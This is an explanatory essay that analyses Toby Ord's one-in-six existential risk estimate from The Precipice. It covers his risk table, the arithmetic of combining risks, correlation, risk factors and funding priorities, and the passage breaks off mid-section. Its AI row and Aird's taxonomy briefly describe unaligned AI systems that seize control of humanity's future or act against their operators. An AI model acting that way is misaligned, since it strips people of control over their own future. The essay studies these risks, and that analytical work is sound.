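# Russian Roulette and Rough Probabilities: Comparing Existential Risks on One Scale

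## The one-in-six estimate and the table behind it

An existential risk is a danger that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers often give each danger a rough probability for the coming century, rank the dangers by probability, and combine the figures into a total. The best-known total is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at around one in six and likened it to Russian roulette.

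In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his own head and pulls the trigger. Each chamber is equally likely to line up with the barrel, so he has a one in six chance, about 17 percent, of shooting himself.

The astronomer Martin Rees had already referred to Russian roulette in a 2003 book on the same subject, but Ord tied the comparison to an itemised estimate. His best guess for the whole twentieth century, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, was about a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. By his estimates, the danger has grown more than tenfold from one century to the next. Most misreadings of the one-in-six figure stem from the word "catastrophe".

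### What Ord counts as a catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest case, but he also includes a global collapse of civilisation that the survivors never recover from and a dystopia that humanity can never escape. He counts all three because each would close off humanity's future as well as wreck the present. He excludes any disaster that people could eventually repair. One that killed half the world's population would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, and he says that new dark ages, however terrible, are not his topic.

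Philosophers prefer this wide concept to plain extinction because it also covers catastrophes that humans survive. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts of the worst outcomes from new technologies worry at least as much about some futures in which humans survive as about extinction, because those futures would be similarly bad.

Ord's concept is still much narrower than "the collapse of civilisation" in ordinary speech, so two estimates can look further apart than they are. In his 2003 book, Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century, which sounds three times as bad as Ord's one in six. When Richard Lofthouse raised the comparison in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), Ord answered that Rees had included collapses after which "things might pick up". Ord had talked to Rees and thought Rees would put the chance of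 extinction below one in six.

*#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), introduced Ord's figures as chances of human extinction. Ord described the total more carefully, as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. A critic who shows that some danger is very unlikely to kill everyone has therefore not shown that Ord's number for it is too high, since part of that number may stand for collapse or dystopia. Because he gives a single figure for each danger, readers cannot work out the probability of extinction from his table.

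In the same interview, Ord explained that he dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies of it. If a large asteroid were on a collision course, there would be a last moment at which a programme to deflect it, or to stockpile enough food, could still succeed. If that moment passed with nothing done, Ord would count the catastrophe as having happened then, even if the impact were years away. Likewise, if warming passes a point of no return this century and brings down civilisation two centuries later, he counts the loss in this century. For AI, the date is when people lose control of their future. He uses this rule because he wants attention on the time when action can still help.

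Under this rule, the hundred-year window includes some losses, mostly from slow dangers, that would fall outside it if they were dated by when people died. The rule also makes the catastrophe hard to observe. People alive in 2120, when Ord's hundred years end, might have passed a point of no return without noticing, and it would take a very long stretch of later history to establish whether a collapse was unrecoverable.

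### The table

Ord divides his total among eleven dangers in chapter 6 of the book. Aird (2020), who built a public database of existential risk estimates, copied out every entry with its odds and percentage. In the table, "anthropogenic" means caused by humans.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's odds for the next hundred years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
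| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | about 10% |
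| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | about 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |

The largest entry is a hundred million times the smallest. The natural dangers add very little to the total, which Ord rounds after combining the rows.

Aird's companion essay, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, explains most of the unclear labels in the table. "Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" include dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has identified yet. Ord himself put "naturally" in quotation marks.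 He groups ordinary pandemics with the human-caused risks because air travel and, in the opposite direction, modern medicine have changed how diseases arise and spread.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an engineered pandemic could come from researchers who make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, states that develop biological weapons, or cults that want to kill everyone. He assigned little of the one-in-thirty risk to research accidents. He reasoned that a modified strain usually stays close to its wild relatives and would still be very unlikely to kill everybody. The larger share of the risk comes from people who set out to design something destructive.

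The AI row is the largest in the table and has the vaguest boundary. "Unaligned" AI is, loosely, AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Aird's essay separates five things that the phrase might cover:

- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try, and make a catastrophic mistake;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that pursue the values people think they hold, when on reflection they would hold others;
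- systems with no goals of their own that upset something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about an AI system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions a slow handover of power to machines, and deliberate misuse, as "other threats". Aird could not find a statement of whether the one-in-ten estimate for AI includes them, so two readers who accept it may be accepting different claims. If it excludes them, either they are covered by one of the catch-all rows or the table omits them, and Ord's figure for AI as a whole would be higher than one in ten.

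### What kind of probability these are

Ord warns readers not to take the table's numbers "to be completely objective" or to be precise. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude (a factor of ten). In the caption he adds that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

These warnings are nearly the same. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten, so a number within a factor of about three of the right value rounds to the right power of ten. Under the caption's warning, the table's estimate for AI could range from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, the one for engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and the one for nuclear war from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300.

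Aird thought a factor of three was surprisingly little uncertainty for such a subject. He suggested that even after years of research, it may be right to stay unsure how many zeros belong on the end of some of these numbers. He also pointed out that the uncertainty cannot be the same for every row, since there are decent models and real data for asteroids but not for most of the other risks. For the biggest risks, the possible error is also lopsided. A risk of one in ten can be at most ten times higher, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it could be a hundred or a thousand times lower. A reader's comment under the essay defended the caption by saying that Ord means he does not expect new information to change his own estimates by more than about a factor of three. This reading makes the caption easier to accept but less useful to anyone else, because an estimate can be stable and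 still be wrong.

The dispute stems from a difference between two kinds of probability. One kind is a counted frequency. Over many rolls of a die, for example, a three comes up about a sixth of the time. The data scientist Steven Stern, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), extends the idea to weather forecasts. Tomorrow happens only once, but one can collect all the days on which a forecaster gave a one-in-six chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a sixth of them. If it did, the forecaster is well calibrated.

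Existential catastrophes offer no such record. Ord says that the risks are unprecedented, so no long-run frequency exists to estimate them from, and that they are too complex for simple mathematics. His figures are judged probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects an event given what that person knows. *A critique of The Precipice* takes his numbers to come from intuition, general knowledge and consultation with experts. Ord's own account is similar. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he reports the scientific figures, the ones "you can stand by", in the chapters on individual dangers, and that he used the table to keep his subjective estimates separate. He did not claim that readers of the chapters would have to reach the same numbers. He published his estimates because he thought vague words would mislead people more.

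In the interview, he also explains how he calculated two of the rows. For AI, he started with a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, a figure he took to match the typical view of AI experts and of the public. He then judged that humanity has an 80 percent chance of coming through that transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50 percent by the remaining 20 percent chance of failure gives the one in ten in the table. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war by a 2 percent chance that such a war would end human potential, which gives one in a thousand. Splitting the estimates this way lets critics see which factor to dispute, but the factors are still judgements. The 2 percent isn't based on repeated observations, and raising it to 4 percent would double the result.

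The asteroid row comes closest to a probability based on counted events. Astronomers have estimated how often bodies more than ten kilometres across strike the Earth, and Ord gives the average as about one century in every 1.5 million. But he called this row subjective too, because whether people could deflect such a body, or survive the impact on stored food, is still a matter of opinion. Stern compares Ord's one in a million with a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of impacts on the Moon and got odds of about 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level hit in the next century. The two estimates differ by a factor of 300, while the table's caption allows for a factor of three. Some of the gap is presumably because Ord's row also includes comets, and collapses that stop short of extinction. Still, if estimates of the best-documented danger in the table differ this much,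 the caption's factor of three looks optimistic for the others.

The revolver's one in six, by contrast, is like a die's, because repeated trials can check it. Anyone could put a dummy round in one chamber, spin the cylinder six hundred times, and find the round under the hammer about a hundred times. Nobody can rerun the century, and the outcome of this one will not settle much. A hundred years without catastrophe would not refute Ord, because his own estimate makes that outcome five times as likely as catastrophe.

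Stern concludes that there is no basis for thinking the table well calibrated, and recommends reading it as Ord's ranking of the risks, in which an asteroid is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than climate change, and climate change less likely than AI. Stern himself would put AI much lower. He is right about calibration, but ranks can't be added together. Ord's total of one in six, and the comparison with Russian roulette based on it, only make sense if the entries are read as approximate probabilities.

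### The response built into the number

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that one in six is his best guess at the chance of catastrophe, allowing for whatever humanity does to protect itself. People often take it as the chance if humanity makes no more effort against these dangers than it does now, but his estimate for that business-as-usual case is about one in three.

He explained the relation with the same revolver. On the present course, two of the six chambers are loaded, so the risk is one in three. He thought humanity would probably remove one bullet before the trigger was pulled, leaving a risk of one in six. If we "really got our act together", he said, we could more or less remove both.

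Ord expected that first bullet to be removed because of how the two largest named dangers are likely to develop. He saw neither unaligned AI nor an engineered pandemic as a threat for the following year. As the technologies mature, he argued, their power will become impossible to ignore, near misses will frighten people, and advocates of caution will persuade a wide public if they make their case well. The one in six therefore depends on a forecast about politics as well as forecasts about the technologies. A reader who accepts all of Ord's views on the technology but expects governments to ignore the warnings could arrive at one in three.

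Ord did not publish the higher figure, one in three, because it assumes business as usual, which is hard to define. Koehler asked whether that meant doing nothing at all, and Ord agreed that it meant something like continuing present efforts. But efforts might stay at their current level or follow their current trend, and the two give different answers. An unconditional probability avoids this problem, but it requires someone issuing a warning to guess how many people will heed it. Ord still wondered whether one in three might be the better headline figure, because it would show the difference between continuing as we are and removing almost all of the risk.

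Ord's later writing gives some evidence on whether the world is responding to these risks as his estimate assumed. *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after the book appeared, returns to four of the largest risks. Covid-19 was the kind of warning he had expected to prompt action. Scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Governments did worse. Biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of panic spending followed by neglect, but in Ord's view even the panic never came, and funding for defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. On nuclear weapons, he saw effort shrinking as the danger rose. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was close to expiring, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on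 nuclear peace had withdrawn. None of this disproves a forecast for a whole century, but for these two dangers the early signs are closer to business as usual than to the response he was counting on.

The estimated risk from climate change, by contrast, fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading well below the worst path that scientists had modelled, partly because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees to between 2.5 and 4. The second change didn't make anyone safer, because the climate's response to carbon dioxide hadn't changed. Researchers had learned that the extreme cases were less likely than they had feared. Either kind of change lowers a judged probability, so a lower number in a revised table would not by itself show that humanity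 had done anything to reduce the risk.

For AI, Ord reported some changes that lowered the risk and others that raised it. The leading systems had become language models, which learn a great deal about human values from their training text and, unlike the systems in his original scenario, are not inherently agents pursuing goals. But he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them, as companies have since done. The race to develop AI had also grown from a few laboratories to include the largest companies on Earth, and such a race creates pressure to cut corners on safety.

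## Adding up and comparing the rows

Ord expressed each of the eleven dangers as a chance over the same hundred years, then combined them to get one in six. The arithmetic is simple, but the total depends on how the dangers are related, which the table doesn't show.

### From one year to a hundred

Many published estimates give a risk per year. Multiplying by 100 gives a good enough estimate of the risk per century when the annual risk is very small, but not when it is larger. Multiplying an annual risk of 1 percent would make catastrophe within the century a certainty, and an annual risk of 2 percent would become an impossible 200 percent.

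*Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* uses a coin to explain the mistake of adding chances together. Someone who tosses it twice, hoping for tails, has a one-half chance each time. Adding the two gives 100 percent, yet heads can easily come up twice. The correct method is to find the chance that the event never happens and subtract it from one. If the chance on each try is p, the chance of escaping both times is (1 − p)^2, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^2, or 2p − p^2. Doubling p gives an answer that is too high by p^2, because it counts the cases where the event happens both times twice. This error can be ignored when p is one in a thousand, since p^2 is then one in a million, but it grows to a quarter when p is a half.

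Over a hundred years the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Annual risk | Multiplied by 100 | Actual risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 0.35% | 35% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 200% | 86.7% |

Aird used this conversion in his database to compare estimates covering different periods. It can change which of two people looks more worried. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30 percent or more. Spread evenly, 30 percent over five centuries is about 6.9 percent per century, which is less than half of Ord's figure, even though Leslie's original number is much higher than Ord's.

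In the other direction, one in six per century is equivalent to an average risk of about 0.18 percent a year, or 1 in 550. Ord doesn't think the risk is the same every year, since he expects little danger from AI or engineered pandemics in the next year and much more later. If the whole one in six were spread evenly over a single decade, the risk would be about 1.8 percent in each of those ten years and zero in the other ninety. When the annual risks differ, the chance of getting through the century is the product of the chances of getting through each year.

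When the annual risk is uncertain, the conversion can also overstate the century risk if we average the possible rates first. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, which converts to 63 percent over the century. Converting each rate before averaging gives the right answer of about 43 percent, the average of zero and 87 percent.

### Three totals from one table

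Dangers combine in the same way as years if they are independent, meaning that knowing one had occurred wouldn't help you predict another. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a mathematical paper on the survival of civilisations, states that the fraction of civilisations that survive every threat is the product of the fractions that survive each one. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving AI, a 29 in 30 chance of surviving engineered pandemics, a 49 in 50 chance of surviving the "other anthropogenic" dangers, and so on down the table. Multiplying all eleven survival chances gives about 82.2 percent, so the total risk is about 17.8 percent.

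The total depends on how much the catastrophes overlap. If no possible future contained more than one of them, the risks would add up to about 19 percent. If every future with one of the less likely catastrophes also contained the AI catastrophe, the total would be 10 percent, the same as the AI risk alone.

According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends treating the risks first as independent, then as fully correlated, then as fully anti-correlated, to see whether the conclusion changes. He expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks".

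Two risks are positively correlated if futures that contain one are more likely than average to contain the other. This can happen when the risks share a cause. For example, if states cannot cooperate, they may fail to control both biological weapons and AI. Risks are negatively correlated if one tends to be absent where the other is present. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous virus might also be strong enough to become a permanent tyranny, so futures with a lower risk of pandemics could have a higher risk of dystopia.

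Positive correlation lowers the total because more of the catastrophes fall in the same futures. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures, of which ten contain an AI catastrophe and three contain an engineered pandemic that ends humanity's prospects. The total risk is 10% if the three are among the ten, and 13% if they are separate. The probability in each row is the same in both cases. People who warn that connected dangers are worse usually mean that one danger makes another more likely, which would raise the probability in the second danger's row.

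The right total also depends on what each row means. If Ord's figure for AI is the chance that AI will be what destroys humanity's potential, the rows are mutually exclusive, because that potential can be lost only once, and the plain sum is correct. If it is the chance that AI would destroy that potential unless something else did so first, the rows can overlap. The plain sum is 19 percent, or 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five. Treating the risks as independent gives 17.8 percent, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. Ord's headline figure of one in six therefore fits independence, or a mild positive correlation, slightly better, though the difference hardly matters with inputs this rough.

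Errors in the rows matter much more. If every row were too low by the factor of three that Ord gives in his caption, the total under independence would be about 47 percent, or nearly three bullets in six chambers. If every row were too high by the same factor, the total would be about 6 percent, or one bullet in sixteen chambers. "One in six" is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the phrase suggests more precision than Ord's estimates have. The errors he describes are too large to distinguish one in six from one in five or one in eight.

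It seems fair to push every row in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but these errors are unlikely to be independent. Ord made all the estimates himself, using a shared assumption about how well humanity will respond. Replacing that assumption with business as usual is enough to double his total. News can also affect several rows at once. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord wrote in the book that it was "almost unthinkable" that any of the great powers would go to war with each other this decade, a passage he later quoted back at himself. A reader who now thinks such a war is more likely has reason to raise the nuclear row, and probably the rows for AI and engineered pandemics too.

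Even if the errors did cancel elsewhere, the AI row would still dominate. Dividing the AI estimate alone by three gives a total of about 12 percent, and multiplying it by three gives 36 percent. Changing the nuclear estimate alone by the same factor moves the total by less than a fifth of a percentage point in either direction. Deleting the seven smallest rows, which include nuclear war, climate change and every natural danger, would lower the total by only about a quarter of a point. Agreement with Ord's total therefore depends mostly on agreement with his AI estimate, and to a lesser extent on his estimates for engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories.

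### What removing a danger would save

People compare risks partly to decide which to reduce, but the probability in a row can be a poor guide to that choice. Ord discusses the odd effects of combining risks in Appendix D. These effects are easiest to see with large probabilities.

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 10 percent and one of 90 percent. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, so the total risk is 91 percent. Removing the 10 percent risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90 percent. Removing the 90 percent risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10 percent, which is 81 times the reduction for a risk only nine times as large.

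Removing a danger helps only in futures where nothing else would have caused a catastrophe. If two independent risks have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, only the larger one occurs in 81 percent of futures, only the smaller one in 1 percent, and both in 9 percent, where removing just one achieves nothing. Success against a large danger makes work on smaller ones more valuable. Once the 90 percent risk is gone, eliminating the 10 percent risk lowers the total risk by the full ten percentage points.

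If the risks are independent, removing one lowers the total risk by its probability multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. Ord's risks are small enough that this multiplication makes little difference. Removing AI would lower the total by about 9.1 percentage points and removing engineered pandemics by about 2.8, a ratio of 3.2 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the table. For someone who put AI at 90 percent and kept Ord's other figures, removing engineered pandemics would lower the total by only about 0.3 points.

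The same calculation shows how Ord's advice about correlation works in practice:

| How the dangers are related | Total risk | Points saved by removing AI | Points saved by removing engineered pandemics | Points saved by removing nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two in the same future | 19.0% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 17.8% | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Complete overlap | 10.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

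On these figures, removing the risk from AI saves the most futures however the risks are related. The value of work on pandemics depends more on that relation. If the risks overlap completely, it is zero, because every future saved from a pandemic would be lost to AI. Nobody believes the overlap is complete, but some positive correlation is likely, and that lowers the figure from 2.8.

### When two numbers can be compared

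Adding or comparing the rows assumes that they measure the same thing, and estimates from different people often don't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI might cause a civilisational disaster, argues that a single extinction probability is informative when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. If they aren't, two estimates that look precise may be about different circumstances.

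The choice of outcome makes the biggest difference, as pandemics show. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed between 5 and 14 percent of the world's population, and that the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed about a tenth. If "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity, there have been perhaps two catastrophic pandemics in the last seven centuries. Neither came close to ending humanity's prospects, and Ord's row for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000. Someone could therefore put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century at several percent without disagreeing with Ord.

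Critics sometimes answer Ord with estimates of extinction alone. Aird records one from James Fodor, who reviewed the book critically in 2020, that puts the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at 0.0002 percent. That is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's one in thirty. Ord's wider definition explains part of the gap, but it can hardly explain most of it, since he attributes most of this danger to deliberately destructive pathogens. Fodor and Ord do disagree, but nobody can tell by how much from the two numbers alone.

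Even within Ord's definition, adding the rows makes sense only if the catastrophes are about equally bad. Risk analysts multiply the probability of an event by the average loss if it happens. By that rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half of humanity's potential counts the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing all of it. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), defends treating the losses as equal. It argues that a permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but that this difference is minor compared with how much worse both are than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential.

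The entry allows two exceptions. First, a future of astronomical suffering would be much worse than extinction, so its probability alone would understate its importance. Second, some dangers come from technologies that could also make the future better. Advanced AI might destroy humanity's potential or help fulfil it, and a measure of risk alone leaves out the benefit. This does not make Ord's 10 percent wrong as a probability of catastrophe, but preventing advanced AI altogether could forfeit benefits that the table leaves out.

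Compared estimates must also assume the same human response to the risk. Ord's figures account for the precautions he expects people to take. Comparing his figure for pandemics with an AI forecast that assumes nobody does anything more about the danger would exaggerate AI's lead.

In practice, the boundaries of the categories cause the most trouble, above all in the AI row. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird tentatively suggested that at least four of the five things "unaligned AI" might cover could contribute substantially to the risk, and that none of those four seemed more important than the other three combined. If he is right, and Ord's one in ten covers only systems that seize control for ends of their own, then the three other kinds must together add at least another 10 percent. If that risk is independent and the rest of the table leaves it out, the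 total rises from about 18 percent to at least 26 percent. This increase, which depends on what "unaligned AI" means, is about as large as the risk from all the rows other than AI combined.

Some scenarios are hard to assign to a single row. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which a very powerful AI system causes in one large event, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that shock were a war, a compiler could enter the loss under AI, nuclear war or both. Entering it under both would count one catastrophe twice, unless the compiler allowed for the overlap when combining the rows.

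Ord's climate row has a similar problem. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse. He had looked at models of up to about 20 degrees of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. His 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the possibility of a mechanism nobody has thought of, just as nobody thought of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, decades after the first nuclear weapons. So the climate row is largely an allowance for the unforeseen, but the table already has a row for unforeseen risks. The two rows are distinct only if that row covers unknown sources of danger and the climate row covers unknown effects of warming.

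The total risk should not depend on how the dangers are divided into rows. If an estimator judges a row first and divides it afterwards, the parts will combine to the original figure, but a rule that gives every category the same starting probability makes the total depend on the number of categories. *Universal Doomsday* treats every chance of surviving a given threat, from zero to one, as equally likely, so the average is one half. With N threats, the chance of long-term survival before any further evidence is therefore one half to the power N. Eleven threats would leave a chance of 1 in 2,048. Splitting Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" into the five dangers it contains would make fifteen threats and cut the chance to 1 in 32,768, although the dangers would be the same. Ord avoids the extreme form of this problem because his figures are judgements about particular dangers. Anyone who feels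 that each item on a list deserves at least some small percentage still faces a milder form.

### Dangers that work through other dangers

Ord's table sorts catastrophes by their immediate cause, so it has no row for conditions that make several of those causes more likely. Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Anything that lowers it is a security factor. A risk factor may or may not be able to cause a catastrophe by itself.

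In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord asked how much the total risk would fall if someone pressed a button that guaranteed no war between great powers for the next hundred years. He thought it would fall by about a tenth, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of the one-in-six total is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points.

He puts nuclear war at 0.1 percent, so great-power war contributes about seventeen times as much to the total as the row where most readers would look for it. Even if peace removed all the nuclear risk, at least 1.6 of the 1.7 percentage points would have to come from other rows, mostly the large ones. A government that fears war may deploy an AI system before it is safe, or start a secret biological weapons programme, and any resulting catastrophe would be counted under AI or engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *Great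 power conflict* also describes how rapid progress in AI could make a great-power war more likely and give the combatants new means of destruction.

The threat of war can raise existential risk even in years when no war takes place, and an estimate of the chance of war would miss this effect. According to the passages quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord thought the threat of great-power war drove most of the existential risk in the last century. He also suggested that the mere possibility of economic stagnation, environmental collapse or a breakdown in the international order could be a risk factor, because it can spread discord or panic.

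Climate change is a smaller case of the same kind. Ord guessed that removing it for a century would lower the total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percent. Aird noticed that this might mean a share of the total risk or percentage points, and concluded that Ord must mean points, since he had called climate change more dangerous as a risk factor than as a direct risk. Ord's reasoning was that governments struggling with a changing climate have less money, attention and goodwill for other problems. He suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that even moderate warming might raise the biggest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. If it raised both, climate change would contribute a little over one percentage point, slightly above the top of his own range. He said he was improvising, but the calculation shows that a small proportional increase in a large risk can exceed the whole of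 a small one.

Ord was more sceptical of what he called double catastrophes, in which two separate disasters coincide. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make some other risk ten times greater. If that other risk is natural pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000, climate change adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If it is engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, climate change adds about 1.5 points. Ord had trouble finding plausible numbers that gave a large result, but he admitted that other people had not tried very hard. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge took climate change more seriously than he did, largely because of such indirect effects.

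Risk factors do not add up to the total risk, even in principle. Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen only if companies were racing one another and regulators were also weak. Either ending the race or strengthening the regulators would remove the whole risk. Each factor therefore accounts for all of it, and adding the two would give twice the actual risk. A second table listing risk factors beside Ord's sources could be useful, but nobody could add its rows together or add them to his.

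*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* for dividing the subject into nearly independent hazards. Its author had seen the same division in a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, which grouped its fellows under AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, with another group for everything else. Nobody was assigned to study vulnerability itself. The criticism seems fair as a description of how researchers organise themselves, but it is only half fair to Ord, because the chapter that contains the table also introduces risk factors and the test for correlation. Still, the table and its total have circulated much more widely than the rest of the chapter, and a person who sees only those will conclude that war between great powers is a minor concern.

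### Why the largest risk may not deserve the next dollar

Ord saw this mistake among his fellow effective altruists. When they hear that someone works on asteroids, he told Wiblin and colleagues, they tend to think that person is tackling the real issue, while someone trying to ease tension between China and America seems to belong to another field. He estimates that great-power war contributes more than ten thousand times as much risk as asteroids and comets.

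The size of a risk is only part of the case for spending money to reduce it. Ord starts from three considerations: importance (the amount of risk), tractability (how much of the risk extra effort would remove), and neglectedness (how little effort is already going into it). Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of what another dollar would achieve. Ord's table covers only importance. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* makes the same point about careers and donations, where the number of available jobs and projects also matters.

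When nothing is known about tractability, or when it is equal for all the risks, Ord recommends that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk. One way to justify this is to suppose that doubling the spending on any risk removes the same fraction of it. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it, so funders do best when that ratio is the same for every risk. On Ord's figures, about $53 of every $100 would go to reducing risk from AI, nearly $18 to engineered pandemics, and 53 cents to nuclear war.

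The result changes if the risks differ in tractability. If doubling the funding removed 5 percent of the risk from engineered pandemics but only 1 percent of the risk from AI, pandemics should get five dollars for every three spent on AI, even though the pandemic risk is a third as large. Nobody has measured either percentage. The split also leaves no separate share for peace between great powers, because the benefits of peace are spread across the other rows.

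Neglect can be easier to observe. When Ord gave the interview, the international convention that bans biological weapons had about the same total budget as an average McDonald's restaurant, while millions of people were already devoting themselves to climate change. But money is an imperfect measure of effort. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* points out that two pandemic preparedness projects that each cost a million dollars reduce neglect equally if we count only dollars, even though one may achieve far more than the other. Ord thought that individual opportunities could differ in value by a factor of a hundred, which is also the ratio between the risks from AI and nuclear war in his table.

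Ord also feared that the idea of risk factors would draw people away from narrow, neglected problems, where he thought much of the value lay. Education, peace and prosperity probably all make existential catastrophe less likely, so almost anyone can describe the work they already wanted to do as protecting humanity's future. Many of these causes are large and well supported, and one more person adds little to them.

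## What follows if the risk returns every century

Ord's one in six covers a single century. Suppose the same risk returned in every later century, as if humanity spun the cylinder and pulled the trigger once per century. The chances of surviving each century multiply, just as they do for single years, so the chance of surviving n centuries would be (5/6)^n. That falls below half after four centuries and to about 16 percent after ten.

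| Centuries | Chance of survival at 1 in 6 per century | Chance of survival at 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 48% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 100 | about 1 in 80 million | 99.0% |

If the risk per century stays at r, humanity survives an average of (1 − r)/r more centuries. This average is five centuries at a risk of 1 in 6, and 9,999 at 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for all natural risks combined. At the lower risk, the chance of survival would stay above half for nearly 700,000 years.

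In *The Precipice*, Ord concluded that a period with a risk this high cannot last. Humanity will either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or suffer an existential catastrophe, probably within a few centuries. This conclusion is hard to dispute if one accepts the estimate, but it doesn't settle which of the two will happen.

The hopeful answer is known as the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that many planets produce a species clever enough to invent technologies that could destroy it. Some of these civilisations limit what they do and survive, while others perish. Writers on existential risk now use the phrase for the hypothesis that the risk is high today and may stay high for a few centuries, but will become very low if humanity survives that long.

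The risk would have to fall enormously for humanity to have a very long future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examined a scenario in which people live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly ninety thousand times lower than one in six.

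### Why a higher risk can make prevention worth less

Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk this century is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly more valuable than other ways of doing good, because so many future lives depend on it. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) argues that the first belief, which seems to support the second, more often undermines it. The paper starts from a model that Ord devised, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model.

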